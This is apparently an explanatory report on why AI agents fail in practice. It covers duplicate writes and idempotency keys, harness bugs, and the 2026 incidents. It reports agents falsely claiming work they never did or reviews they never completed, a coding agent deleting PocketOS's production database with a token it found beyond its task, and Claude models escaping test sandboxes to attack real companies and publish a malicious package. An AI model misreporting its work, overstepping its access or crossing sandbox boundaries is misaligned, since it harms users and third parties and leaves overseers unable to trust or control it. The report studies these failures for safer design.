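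Real services also delete keys after a time. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says the company keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its interface, and that reusing a key after it has been removed can start a new payment. Chargebee, a billing service, honours a key for only 30 minutes. If the airline's customer returns to a saved conversation after a week, the harness must not resend the old request, even with the original key. Stripe advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original payment.

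A key also doesn't always show whether the action succeeded. Stripe saves the first result for each key and returns it for every repeat, and that result can be a server error even though the payment may have gone through (Stripe's *Idempotent requests*). Retrying with the same key is safe, but the agent will keep getting the saved error, so someone has to look up the payment. A model might treat the key as broken and retry with a new one, which could charge the customer again.

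The Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, has no standard idempotency key that would let every tool recognize a repeated request. Under its July 2026 revision, a harness that loses the connection before it gets a response must send the request again with a new request ID, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The request ID therefore can't serve as an idempotency key, and the list of changes doesn't add a separate one. A server can label a tool as safe to repeat, but the label is only a hint. Li argues that the protocol should include a standard key, a way to look up the status of every write, and stated limits on delays.

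### Waiting instead

An airline that can't change its payment service could have the harness wait before it checks. Li tested this with four models. When the write always ran after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised exactly-once success from 39% to 99% and added about one simulated minute to each run. With a one-minute wait, success was 43%.

Waiting worked much less well when the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours:

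| Longest delay the harness allows for | Late writes it covers | Exactly-once success | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent) | – | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 12% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 62% | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 82% | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| No waiting, but keys on every write | – | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

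The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, and real delays may usually be much shorter. But the airline can't know how long to wait unless the payment service states a limit, and Li notes that few services do.

Waiting may still work for an $80 fee, because the airline can collect it an hour later without harm. The agent can confirm the new flight now and leave the harness to settle the payment. Waiting wouldn't work for a customer who needs her ticket before the gate closes.

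### Retries the model never learns about

Many harnesses retry failed calls automatically. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites a plugin in Google's Agent Development Kit, a popular toolkit for building agents, that retries a failed tool up to three times, and a similar component in LangChain. Automatic retries are useful for reading data, since a repeated read does no harm, but they are risky for a payment, which could go through twice.

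Li tested a version of the harness that repeated a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit error, without telling the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% overall, and from 79% to 51% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol would normally have checked before trying again, but the harness had already repeated the write by the time the model received a result.

The effect of automatic retries depends heavily on the type of error. When the harness repeated a call only after errors that showed the service hadn't run it, the results were about the same as with no automatic retries. Stripe's libraries can also retry payments safely because they attach the same key to each attempt.

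A harness can also prevent some duplicates. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built a layer that intercepts ambiguous failures. It checks whether the action took effect and, only if the check finds no effect, retries the action with an idempotency key. They tested the layer on two tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate when faults were most frequent.

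| Task | Plain retries | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer and send a welcome message | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% |

The share of customers correctly activated also rose, from 64% to 100%. But this comparison favours the new layer, because the agent without it had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys, which frontier models wouldn't normally do. The test used only one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, which is small.

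Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. It produced fewer duplicates than the full version (20% against 28%) and completed more tasks (80% against 72%). These differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that the check provides most of the benefit and that each retry adds risk.

Li reproduced this layer and found that it made almost no difference to frontier models, which already check. Li's more elaborate version, called a guard, also attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the stated lag, blocks repeats of writes that nobody can check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. It takes fewer than 200 lines of code. With the original contracts, the guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for mai-code-1.1-flash, the weakest of the four models in that test, but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%.

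The guard made GPT-6 Sol slightly worse. The model duplicated late writes 71% of the time with the guard, up from 50% without it, because the guard had told the model that it would check before any identical retry. The model then asked the operator for help less often (in 3% of runs instead of 12%) and relied on a check that couldn't detect a late request. A harness should therefore tell the model when an outcome is unknown, without implying that the harness will resolve the uncertainty.

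Li tested a hypothetical guard that knew about every request still in transit, and it reached only 87% success. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from requests that the network had delivered twice to services that didn't accept keys. When every write accepted a key and the ordinary guard attached it, success reached 99%.

The choice of harness hardly affected how often duplicates occurred. With the original contracts, the three production harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for the minimal one. When GPT-5.6 Sol had keys for every write, it produced no duplicates in any of the four harnesses. Li gave all the harnesses the same extra instructions and limited them to the same tools, so harnesses in ordinary use may differ more.

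### Justified and lucky retries

A count of duplicates can make a reckless agent look safe. If an agent repeats an $80 payment without a key, and the first request happens to have got lost, the customer pays once and the record looks perfect. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, published in October, judge the decision separately from its result. A retry is justified in either of two cases:

- The service guarantees that repeating the request with this key has no further effect.
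- The evidence proves that the original request had no effect and never will.

A decision is tested by replaying it in every situation that fits what the model saw. The table shows how many times the action takes effect when a request has timed out and a read-back finds nothing.

| Decision | The request got lost | The request is late | It ran, but the read is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
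| Retry with another key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry without the original key succeeds in only one of the three situations, and the model can't determine which one applies. Not retrying avoids a duplicate, but the action may never happen.

The benchmark has four software tasks, such as creating a bug report, and the model makes one decision per run. The prompt gives the original key and explains exactly how keys work. Some versions also include a second key that offers no protection, and the researchers varied only that key's description.

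GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the wrong key an "Alternative key string". When the prompt labeled it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in only 10 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and left the matter open in 19. Replaying these decisions gave 41 perfect outcomes, but 11 of those came from retries with the wrong key when the request had been lost. A benchmark that checked only outcomes would have counted those 11 as successes.

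GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the correct key every time. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, and Luna might do better with it on. Luna's mistake is understandable, because the name "recovery key" suggests that the key is meant for recovery. But the mistake can cause a second payment, and it wouldn't happen if the harness supplied the key.

Code can also apply the rule for justified retries. The system from Zhu and colleagues tracks every situation that fits the evidence and blocks any action that would be unsafe in even the least likely of them. When it also recommended a next step, two small models completed 30 of 58 tasks safely, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. But the researchers gave the system a full list of the ways each request could go wrong, which an airline wouldn't have.

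### Reports of success after a duplicate

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate. In 90% of them, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no uncertain operations, so someone reading the report would have had no reason to look for a problem.

The agent often didn't have the information to report the duplicate, even though the omission looks dishonest. More than four-fifths of the duplicates came from requests that were late or arrived twice. When a request arrived twice, the agent saw only one success message, and when a request was late, the second copy often appeared after the agent's last check. The agent couldn't lie about a duplicate it didn't know about, so these cases differ from reports of work that an agent never did.

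Claude Opus 5.5 did have the timeout of its first LinkedIn request in its context, though, and the final report had a place to list uncertain operations. An accurate report would have listed the first attempt as one that timed out and might still appear, so leaving it out is a failure of the model. The cause could be carelessness, too much trust in the read-back, or a preference for reporting success. The study can't distinguish between these, because Li graded the agents' actions and reports, not their reasoning.

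The argument for blaming the model is stronger when it could have checked whether the first attempt succeeded but didn't. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini got a server error after sending an email, immediately sent it again and ended the run. It had a tool for searching sent mail, although it would have had to wait for the sent folder to update. The model may have inferred that the first email had failed, but it had no good evidence for that.

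More honest models would report more of these uncertainties, but code can report them more reliably. The harness records every write that ended in a timeout or a server error, so it can list them in the final report even if the model omits them. It can also check again after the conversation ends. The airline's harness could look up the customer's charges the next day and refund the extra $80. This check would also catch a payment that the network had delivered twice, which would not appear in any list of errors.

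## Model outputs that the harness mishandles

Some failures begin with what the model writes, because the harness can mishandle any output that its programmers didn't expect.

Chen and colleagues, who described the compaction failure in Codex issue 5957, searched for such cases in the public issue trackers of four open-source projects. Codex and Gemini CLI are coding agents, while LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. The researchers started with all 32,373 issues that users had opened by April 2026 and filtered out feature requests, bugs that never reach a model, and issues with little discussion, which left 3,037. Two researchers read those and kept the 255 in which the failure depended on a particular response from the model.

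| What the user saw | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
| Raw error message in place of an answer | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Silent errors make up 42% of the reports. Their true share is probably higher, because users are less likely to notice and report a silent error than a crash. The figures don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. They cover only bugs that people discussed, and the researchers required more discussion for some projects than for others.

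### Malformed output and ignored instructions

Most harnesses check the form of the model's output, for example whether a tool call has a name and arguments. They rarely check whether the output follows the instructions in the prompt.

In LangChain issue 1358, a developer connected a conversational agent to flan-t5-xl, a small and now very old model. The harness searched the model's output for labelled lines such as "Thought:" and "Action:" to extract the next tool call. The model instead wrote, "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The parser found no action and raised an exception, which crashed the agent. The report received a thumbs-up from 124 people.

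The parser accepts a well-formed tool call even if the user never agreed to the action, as when an agent charged an airline customer $80 without the customer's agreement. Codex issue 5807, in which the agent overwrote a user's changes, was another failure of this kind.

The same difference appears across the whole sample:

| What the model did | Reports | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 54 (81%) |
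| Gave a tool an unexpected argument | 62 | 9 (15%) |
| Broke the expected message format | 49 | 19 (39%) |
| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't handle | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Made a false claim about its work or the user's system | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Filled the context with too much text | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | 0 |

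Ignored instructions and false claims led to silent errors in 72 of 87 reports (83%), compared with 36 of the other 168 reports (21%). The definitions account for part of this gap, because the researchers counted an output as an ignored instruction only if it was well formed, so nothing in its format would make the parser reject it.

Harnesses don't always catch malformed output either, as the 19 silent format errors show. Some accept loosely formatted text, which prevents crashes. In LangChain issue 11408, the harness expected YES or NO, but the model wrote "Not relevant (NO)", so the developers changed the parser to accept such replies. That is reasonable here, but a parser that misreads a reply produces a silent error instead of a crash, as STORM's topic check does.

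In some reports the model did nothing wrong. In Codex issue 4337, an ordinary shell command timed out. The harness stopped the main process but left a second process running, which kept the output channel open. The harness then waited for that output to end, and the agent hung, which only better harness code would have prevented.

### One bad argument, several results

Unexpected arguments led to 19 crashes, 19 retry loops, 14 raw error messages, 9 silent errors and one hang. The result depends largely on which part of the harness deals with the problem. Suppose the airline's model calls the booking-reading tool but leaves out the booking number:

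- The harness may let the tool's exception end the run. This is common in LangChain, where 11 of 12 such reports were crashes.
- The harness may return the error to the model, which can then ask the customer for the number or make the same bad call again. Gemini CLI often works this way, and 13 of its 29 reports were retry loops.
- The harness may show the programming error as the tool's output. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 reports were of this kind.

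In CrewAI issue 668, the model called a tool that puts a question to another agent, but didn't name the agent. The code used an empty value for the name and then tried to process it as text. The user saw only the raw error "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'", which was unhelpful because it doesn't mention the missing name.

Gemini CLI's errors are clearer but don't always help. In issue 5629, the model tried to replace text that didn't exactly match anything in the file, and the tool reported that it had found no occurrences. The model reread the file, made the same kind of mistake and continued until it reached the step limit or the user closed the session.

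Returning the error to the model is usually the best of these responses, because it gives the model a chance to recover. It works better if the harness checks the arguments before running the tool, names the one that is wrong and limits the number of attempts. Gemini CLI's developers added such a check after issue 533, so the harness now rejects a request to read a file without a path. A better model would leave out fewer arguments, but the damage from each omission would still depend on the harness.

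### A correct tool call that changes on the way

Sometimes the model supplies a correct argument and other software alters it. In Gemini CLI issue 3037, the model used backticks (`) in its description of a code change. The harness passed the description through the shell, which treats text between backticks as a command. As a result, the text between the backticks disappeared from the description.

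Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands from real Claude Code and Codex sessions on Windows. They selected 11,982 that were at risk of being changed before reaching the next program, such as those with long text or certain backslashes and quotation marks. Without running these commands, they compared what the model had written with what the next program would receive, and found that ten percent had changed.

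Claude Code most often altered commands by merging two backslashes into one. In 81% of those cases, the wrong command ran without an error. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex passed on every command unchanged, though some other harnesses altered commands there too.

When an altered command did fail, the error message was misleading. The sessions contained 426 errors in which Bash or Python couldn't parse a command. In 306 of them, the model had written valid text, and software between the model and the program had changed it. Each of these errors looked like a mistake in the model's own text, so the model could waste several attempts rewriting a correct command. A more capable model might infer the cause, but the direct fix is in the harness. Yang and colleagues' repair passes the command through a file or another channel that the faulty step doesn't parse, and refuses the call if no such channel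 exists. It recovered 79% of the benchmark failures that involved an altered command.

### The sub-agent that delegated its work

An agent can give part of its task to a second agent, called a sub-agent. In Codex issue 13491, the main agent started a sub-agent with an option that copies the main agent's context. The harness added an instruction to the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task. But the copied context was about delegating work, and the sub-agent continued to act as a main agent and tried to start sub-agents of its own.

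Each attempt was a valid tool call, so the parser accepted it. The model didn't follow an instruction in its context, and a better model might have. The harness also made the mistake more likely by supplying a long history meant for a different role, with a short correction at the end. It could have passed only the assigned task and the facts needed for it.

Code can also directly stop sub-agents from delegating. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes a nesting limit that by default lets the main agent start sub-agents but prevents them from starting their own. The page warns that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", which uses more tokens and computing power. The default limit reduces the resources that a sub-agent's mistake can waste, but doesn't ensure that the sub-agent does its assigned work.

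### Reports of work that never happened

In Codex issue 6562, the agent wrote a report that read like a successful test of a web application. It said it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to the necessary tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls.

This false report involves no tool call that a gate could reject. Nothing in the context supported the claim, so the failure is the model's, unlike most of the unreported duplicates in Li's experiment. It isn't clear whether the model was trying to appear successful or was just producing the kind of text that usually follows such a request.

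Recent models still make false claims about their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to report what they had covered. The files fit within every model's context. The researchers counted a file as covered if a tool's output included even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

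In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention that it had read only part of the material. Both count as misleading in the table.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% |
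| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |

More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. These rates don't apply to agent work in general, because the researchers chose large collections of files after smaller ones failed to produce false claims reliably.

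Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. OpenAI has said that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced the model's false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

False reports are common in everyday work too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, even though such episodes became less frequent overall. The figure excludes false reports that developers believed.

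A false claim can also lead to a real side effect. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page but hadn't taken the snapshot it needed to view the page. The agent then created two real calendar events, with flight times and the status "confirmed".

Code can catch some of these claims by comparing them with the record of tool calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) flags a run if no tool returned output but the final answer asserts a result from a tool. This rule could miss a case like issue 6562, because a single unrelated tool result would let the run pass. A stricter check would look for a tool call behind each claim.

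This is practical for the airline, whose agent takes only a few kinds of action. The harness can write "Your booking is cancelled" itself, and only after the cancellation tool returns success. A coding agent does too many different things for fixed sentences to cover, but its harness can attach a list of the commands that ran and the files the agent opened. The user in issue 6562 could then have seen at once that the browser test was missing.

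### Failures without an owner

Users and developers often want different repairs. Chen and colleagues found that users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it in 168 of the 255 reports (66%), including five in which they also blamed the model. Developers merged a harness fix in 62 cases (24%) and attributed the failure to the model in 39 (15%). They took no clear position in 116 (46%) and didn't reply in 38 (15%).

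| What the model did | Harness fix merged | Developer blamed the model | No clear position or no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an unexpected argument | 22 | 5 | 35 |
| Broke the message format | 18 | 5 | 26 |
| Ignored an instruction | 11 | 22 | 34 |
| Made a false claim | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| All 255 reports | 62 | 39 | 154 |

Users and developers openly disagreed in only 19 reports (7%), where the user asked for a harness fix and the developer blamed the model. Much more often, nobody made a decision, even when a user had already written a fix. Users submitted code for a harness fix in 114 cases, and developers merged 43.

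In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote that it was continuing with the task and would return once it had finished, but its turn had ended and no work was being done. A user asked for Codex to notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model through training. Training could make such promises less common, but the harness could also display that the turn is over, since it has that information whatever the model writes.

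Failures like these have no owner partly because developers often can't reproduce them. The model may respond differently the next time, or the failure may depend on a long conversation that the user hasn't shared. Developers also can't show that a fix works if they can't trigger the bug.

Attributing a failure to the model doesn't necessarily determine who will fix it. The developers of LangChain and CrewAI can't retrain the many models that their users connect. OpenAI and Google make both a harness and the models usually used with it, but a user who needs a fix today may have to wait for a new model, which may not behave differently.

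The model and the harness are also hard to separate. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness". This may help explain why broken message formats account for only 10 of the 172 reports about Codex and Gemini CLI, but 39 of the 83 about the two frameworks. Because of this training, changing the harness can also affect habits the model learned.

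Ordinary logs can make a harness failure look like the model's mistake. Yang and colleagues compared several methods for diagnosing 102 failed commands. According to human reviewers and further tests, software between the model and the program had caused 56 of the failures. A judge model that read the full log attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model. The log contained the command and the error, but not the altered text that the program had received. A method that compared the text at each step correctly identified 54 of the 56, with one false alarm.

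Harnesses should save the model's exact output, the tool call they parsed from it, and what the tool received. Developers can then replay that output through a changed harness without waiting for the model to repeat its mistake. If the new harness handles the output safely, the fix is worth having even if a later model never makes that mistake again.

### What other bug collections contain

Other studies of agent bugs report different results, mainly because they collect and classify the bugs differently. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, January 2026) classified 1,268 bugs by type of mistake, root cause and effect. Most came from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask for help. Crashes made up 61% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 47% of those from GitHub, compared with 28% in Chen and colleagues' sample. Silent failures made up only 1.6% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 5.6% of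 the GitHub ones.

Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Islam and colleagues count incorrect output separately. Adding it raises the figures to about 18% and 21%, still well below the 42% that Chen and colleagues found. The source of the data probably explains much of the rest, since programmers building an agent often ask for help when it stops with an error, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' reports come from people using a finished product. The January categories also mostly describe mistakes that are clearly the programmer's own, such as faulty logic or incompatible library versions.

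*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, a 2026 study, sorts more than 3,800 bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code by where they occur. Chen and colleagues left these tools out. About 38% of the bugs affected the step where the agent invokes a tool, and 25% affected how commands are executed. Many of these are ordinary software faults that would occur whatever the model wrote.

*AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, September 2026) collects 200 harness bugs that developers can reproduce automatically. Tools account for 31.5% of them, and context and memory for 30.5%. Each bug comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The test can replace the live model with a fixed response, so unpredictable output doesn't affect the result.

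But this collection includes only bugs for which developers have merged a fix. In Chen and colleagues' sample, that rule would exclude at least 193 of the 255 reports, including 19 of the 20 false claims. The collection is useful for testing repairs to harness code, but a team using it to decide what to fix first would find few cases like issue 6562.

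## Actions that take effect without passing the check

The airline's gate rejects every forbidden cancellation that reaches it. But suppose the agent can also run commands on one of the airline's computers, and a file there contains a staff password for the booking system. If the agent cancels a booking with that password, the record changes and the gate never runs. The gate's log has no entry for that cancellation, so nothing in the log looks wrong.

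A reference monitor has to check every action, but a new tool, a forgotten password or an open network connection can let actions bypass it even if nobody changes the monitor itself. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tested a design that checked every tool call and found that 8 of 15 test actions still took effect unchecked. Two incidents in 2026 had similar causes. In one, a credential (a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission) allowed far more than its owner intended. In the other, a network was open when everyone believed it was closed.

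### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

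The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

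The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026). Crane's post, written before the recovery, describes the missing months as lost.

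Crane says that customers couldn't limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full authority. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a token could be limited to as little as a single project or environment, and that PocketOS had one with the broadest access. It concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

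Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act, but not what it can do there. A token for staging alone would probably have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS couldn't have used it to manage the live service's domains, if that was what it needed. For that job, a useful token would allow domain changes but not deletions.

Railway's safeguard against accidental deletion covered only its dashboard, where anyone who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately, and the agent sent its request that way. A week later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for requests from programs.

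### Permission and decision

The token gave the agent permission to delete the data, and the model decided to use that permission. Changing only the permission or only the decision shows how different the two are.

If the token had allowed only domain changes, Railway would have refused the request, even with the same model. PocketOS would have lost nothing, and might never have learned that its agent had tried to delete a volume. An agent with a more careful model would have reported the mismatch and asked what to do, but the original token would still have been in the file, where another agent, a faulty script or an intruder could use it.

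The model's decision was bad regardless of what the token allowed. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that token for the task. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. If that is true, it didn't mean to destroy live data, but it still made an irreversible change based on a guess.

That explanation is weak evidence, though, because a model asked to explain an action writes new text, which may give a plausible cause rather than the real one. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The actions are better evidence, and Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

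The agent also quoted a rule it had broken, which forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's literal wording doesn't cover databases, and a gate that enforced only that wording would have allowed the deletion. A good model should have understood that the rule's purpose also covered deleting a database.

Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and wants enforcement in the token system and in the service that carries out the deletion. That is the right way to fix the permission problem, but it doesn't excuse the model's decision. Crane says the model's responsibility deserves a separate account.

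### Security tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

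All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a test machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed. The safeguards that block hacking in released models were switched off, as is normal in capability tests.

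- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in one of them it deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model went on to reach a security company's database.
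- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it then broke into an outside party's machine.

The test network wasn't sealed, although everyone had assumed it was. Because they relied on that assumption, there were few other safeguards. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits, and nobody monitored the runs closely enough to intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense".

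In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This was a reasonable first reading, because the models had been instructed to attack and falsely told that nothing outside was reachable, and their written reasoning often called their surroundings a simulation. On that reading, they followed their instructions without knowing that they could reach anything outside.

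### What the configuration error hid

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its new assessment identified two alignment failures, which were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

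The researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points and changed what the model saw. In one experiment, they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. If the only cause had been a false belief that the target wasn't real, the new evidence should have stopped many more of those attacks.

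Mythos 5 abandoned that route when told explicitly in a message that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

The researchers also showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model's reasoning described them that way at about 1% of its steps. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copies had to answer whether the system was real and the original model didn't. But the original model did consider the question, since it called the results part of a simulation at 72% of its steps.

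Reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restricting it to the systems named in its task was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when the message came three turns earlier. A rule that an airline states only in the prompt may weaken in the same way, although the airline's agent, unlike Mythos 5 in these replays, isn't instructed to break into anything.

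Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. Clearer limits would therefore have prevented much of the harm. The model was still at fault, because it questioned whether it had authority in only 1.5% of replays.

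The internal research model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. When new instructions gave the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay soon after losing its target. This result and the early Opus 4.6's eight failed attempts to quit suggest that a working exit is a valuable part of a harness and takes little effort to add.

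The configuration error hid the alignment failures because it could innocently explain each harmful action. Anthropic could have closed the network, seen the incidents end and concluded that it had found the whole cause. A reckless model harms nobody in a sealed network, and may look merely persistent. But the error also exposed the recklessness, which Anthropic's testing before release had missed. To separate the two causes, the researchers had to correct the model's information and see whether its behaviour changed.

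These findings come from Anthropic, which made the models, and other models graded most of the replays. The replays start from records that contain bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they did. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### Fix the boundary or fix the model

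The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents stem from a problem in the supply of tests rather than four independent model failures, because one outside company built all four environments. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended.

Starting with the boundary makes sense because engineers can test it before a run and it works whichever model is inside. Models also run so often that rare lapses add up. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, and a model that behaved well in 99.99% of them would still have misbehaved about 14 times. Misbehavior can be far more common than that. In AuthorizationBench, agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of the deliberately tempting tasks. A capable system looking for a way to finish its task will eventually try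 whatever it can reach, including a gap nobody knew about.

The argument for fixing the model starts from the same gaps. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models had been getting out through open connections since January before anyone noticed in July. Useful agents also need some real access. The airline's agent handles bookings, so no boundary can keep it away from them. If every boundary has gaps and every useful agent has some power, safety depends partly on what the model does when it has the opportunity to cause harm.

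Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. One set of tasks had no solution within the permitted limits. In another set, on ordinary programming work, the model could succeed only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
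| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models in the table did much better than Mythos 5, but on severely harmful actions they did no better than the older Opus 4.7. The first column therefore shows one unusually bad model more than steady progress. The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

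Fixing the model can also have drawbacks. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The second version was trained without those tasks and had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out the training on obstacles, and doubts that this training made the first version seem lazy.

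Better training leads an agent to attempt fewer unchecked actions, and a better boundary blocks more of the ones it still attempts. A company already using an agent should fix the boundary first, because it can do so within a week and check the result. It still needs to find out what the agent was attempting, since the next gap will be somewhere else.

### Limits that work without the model's cooperation

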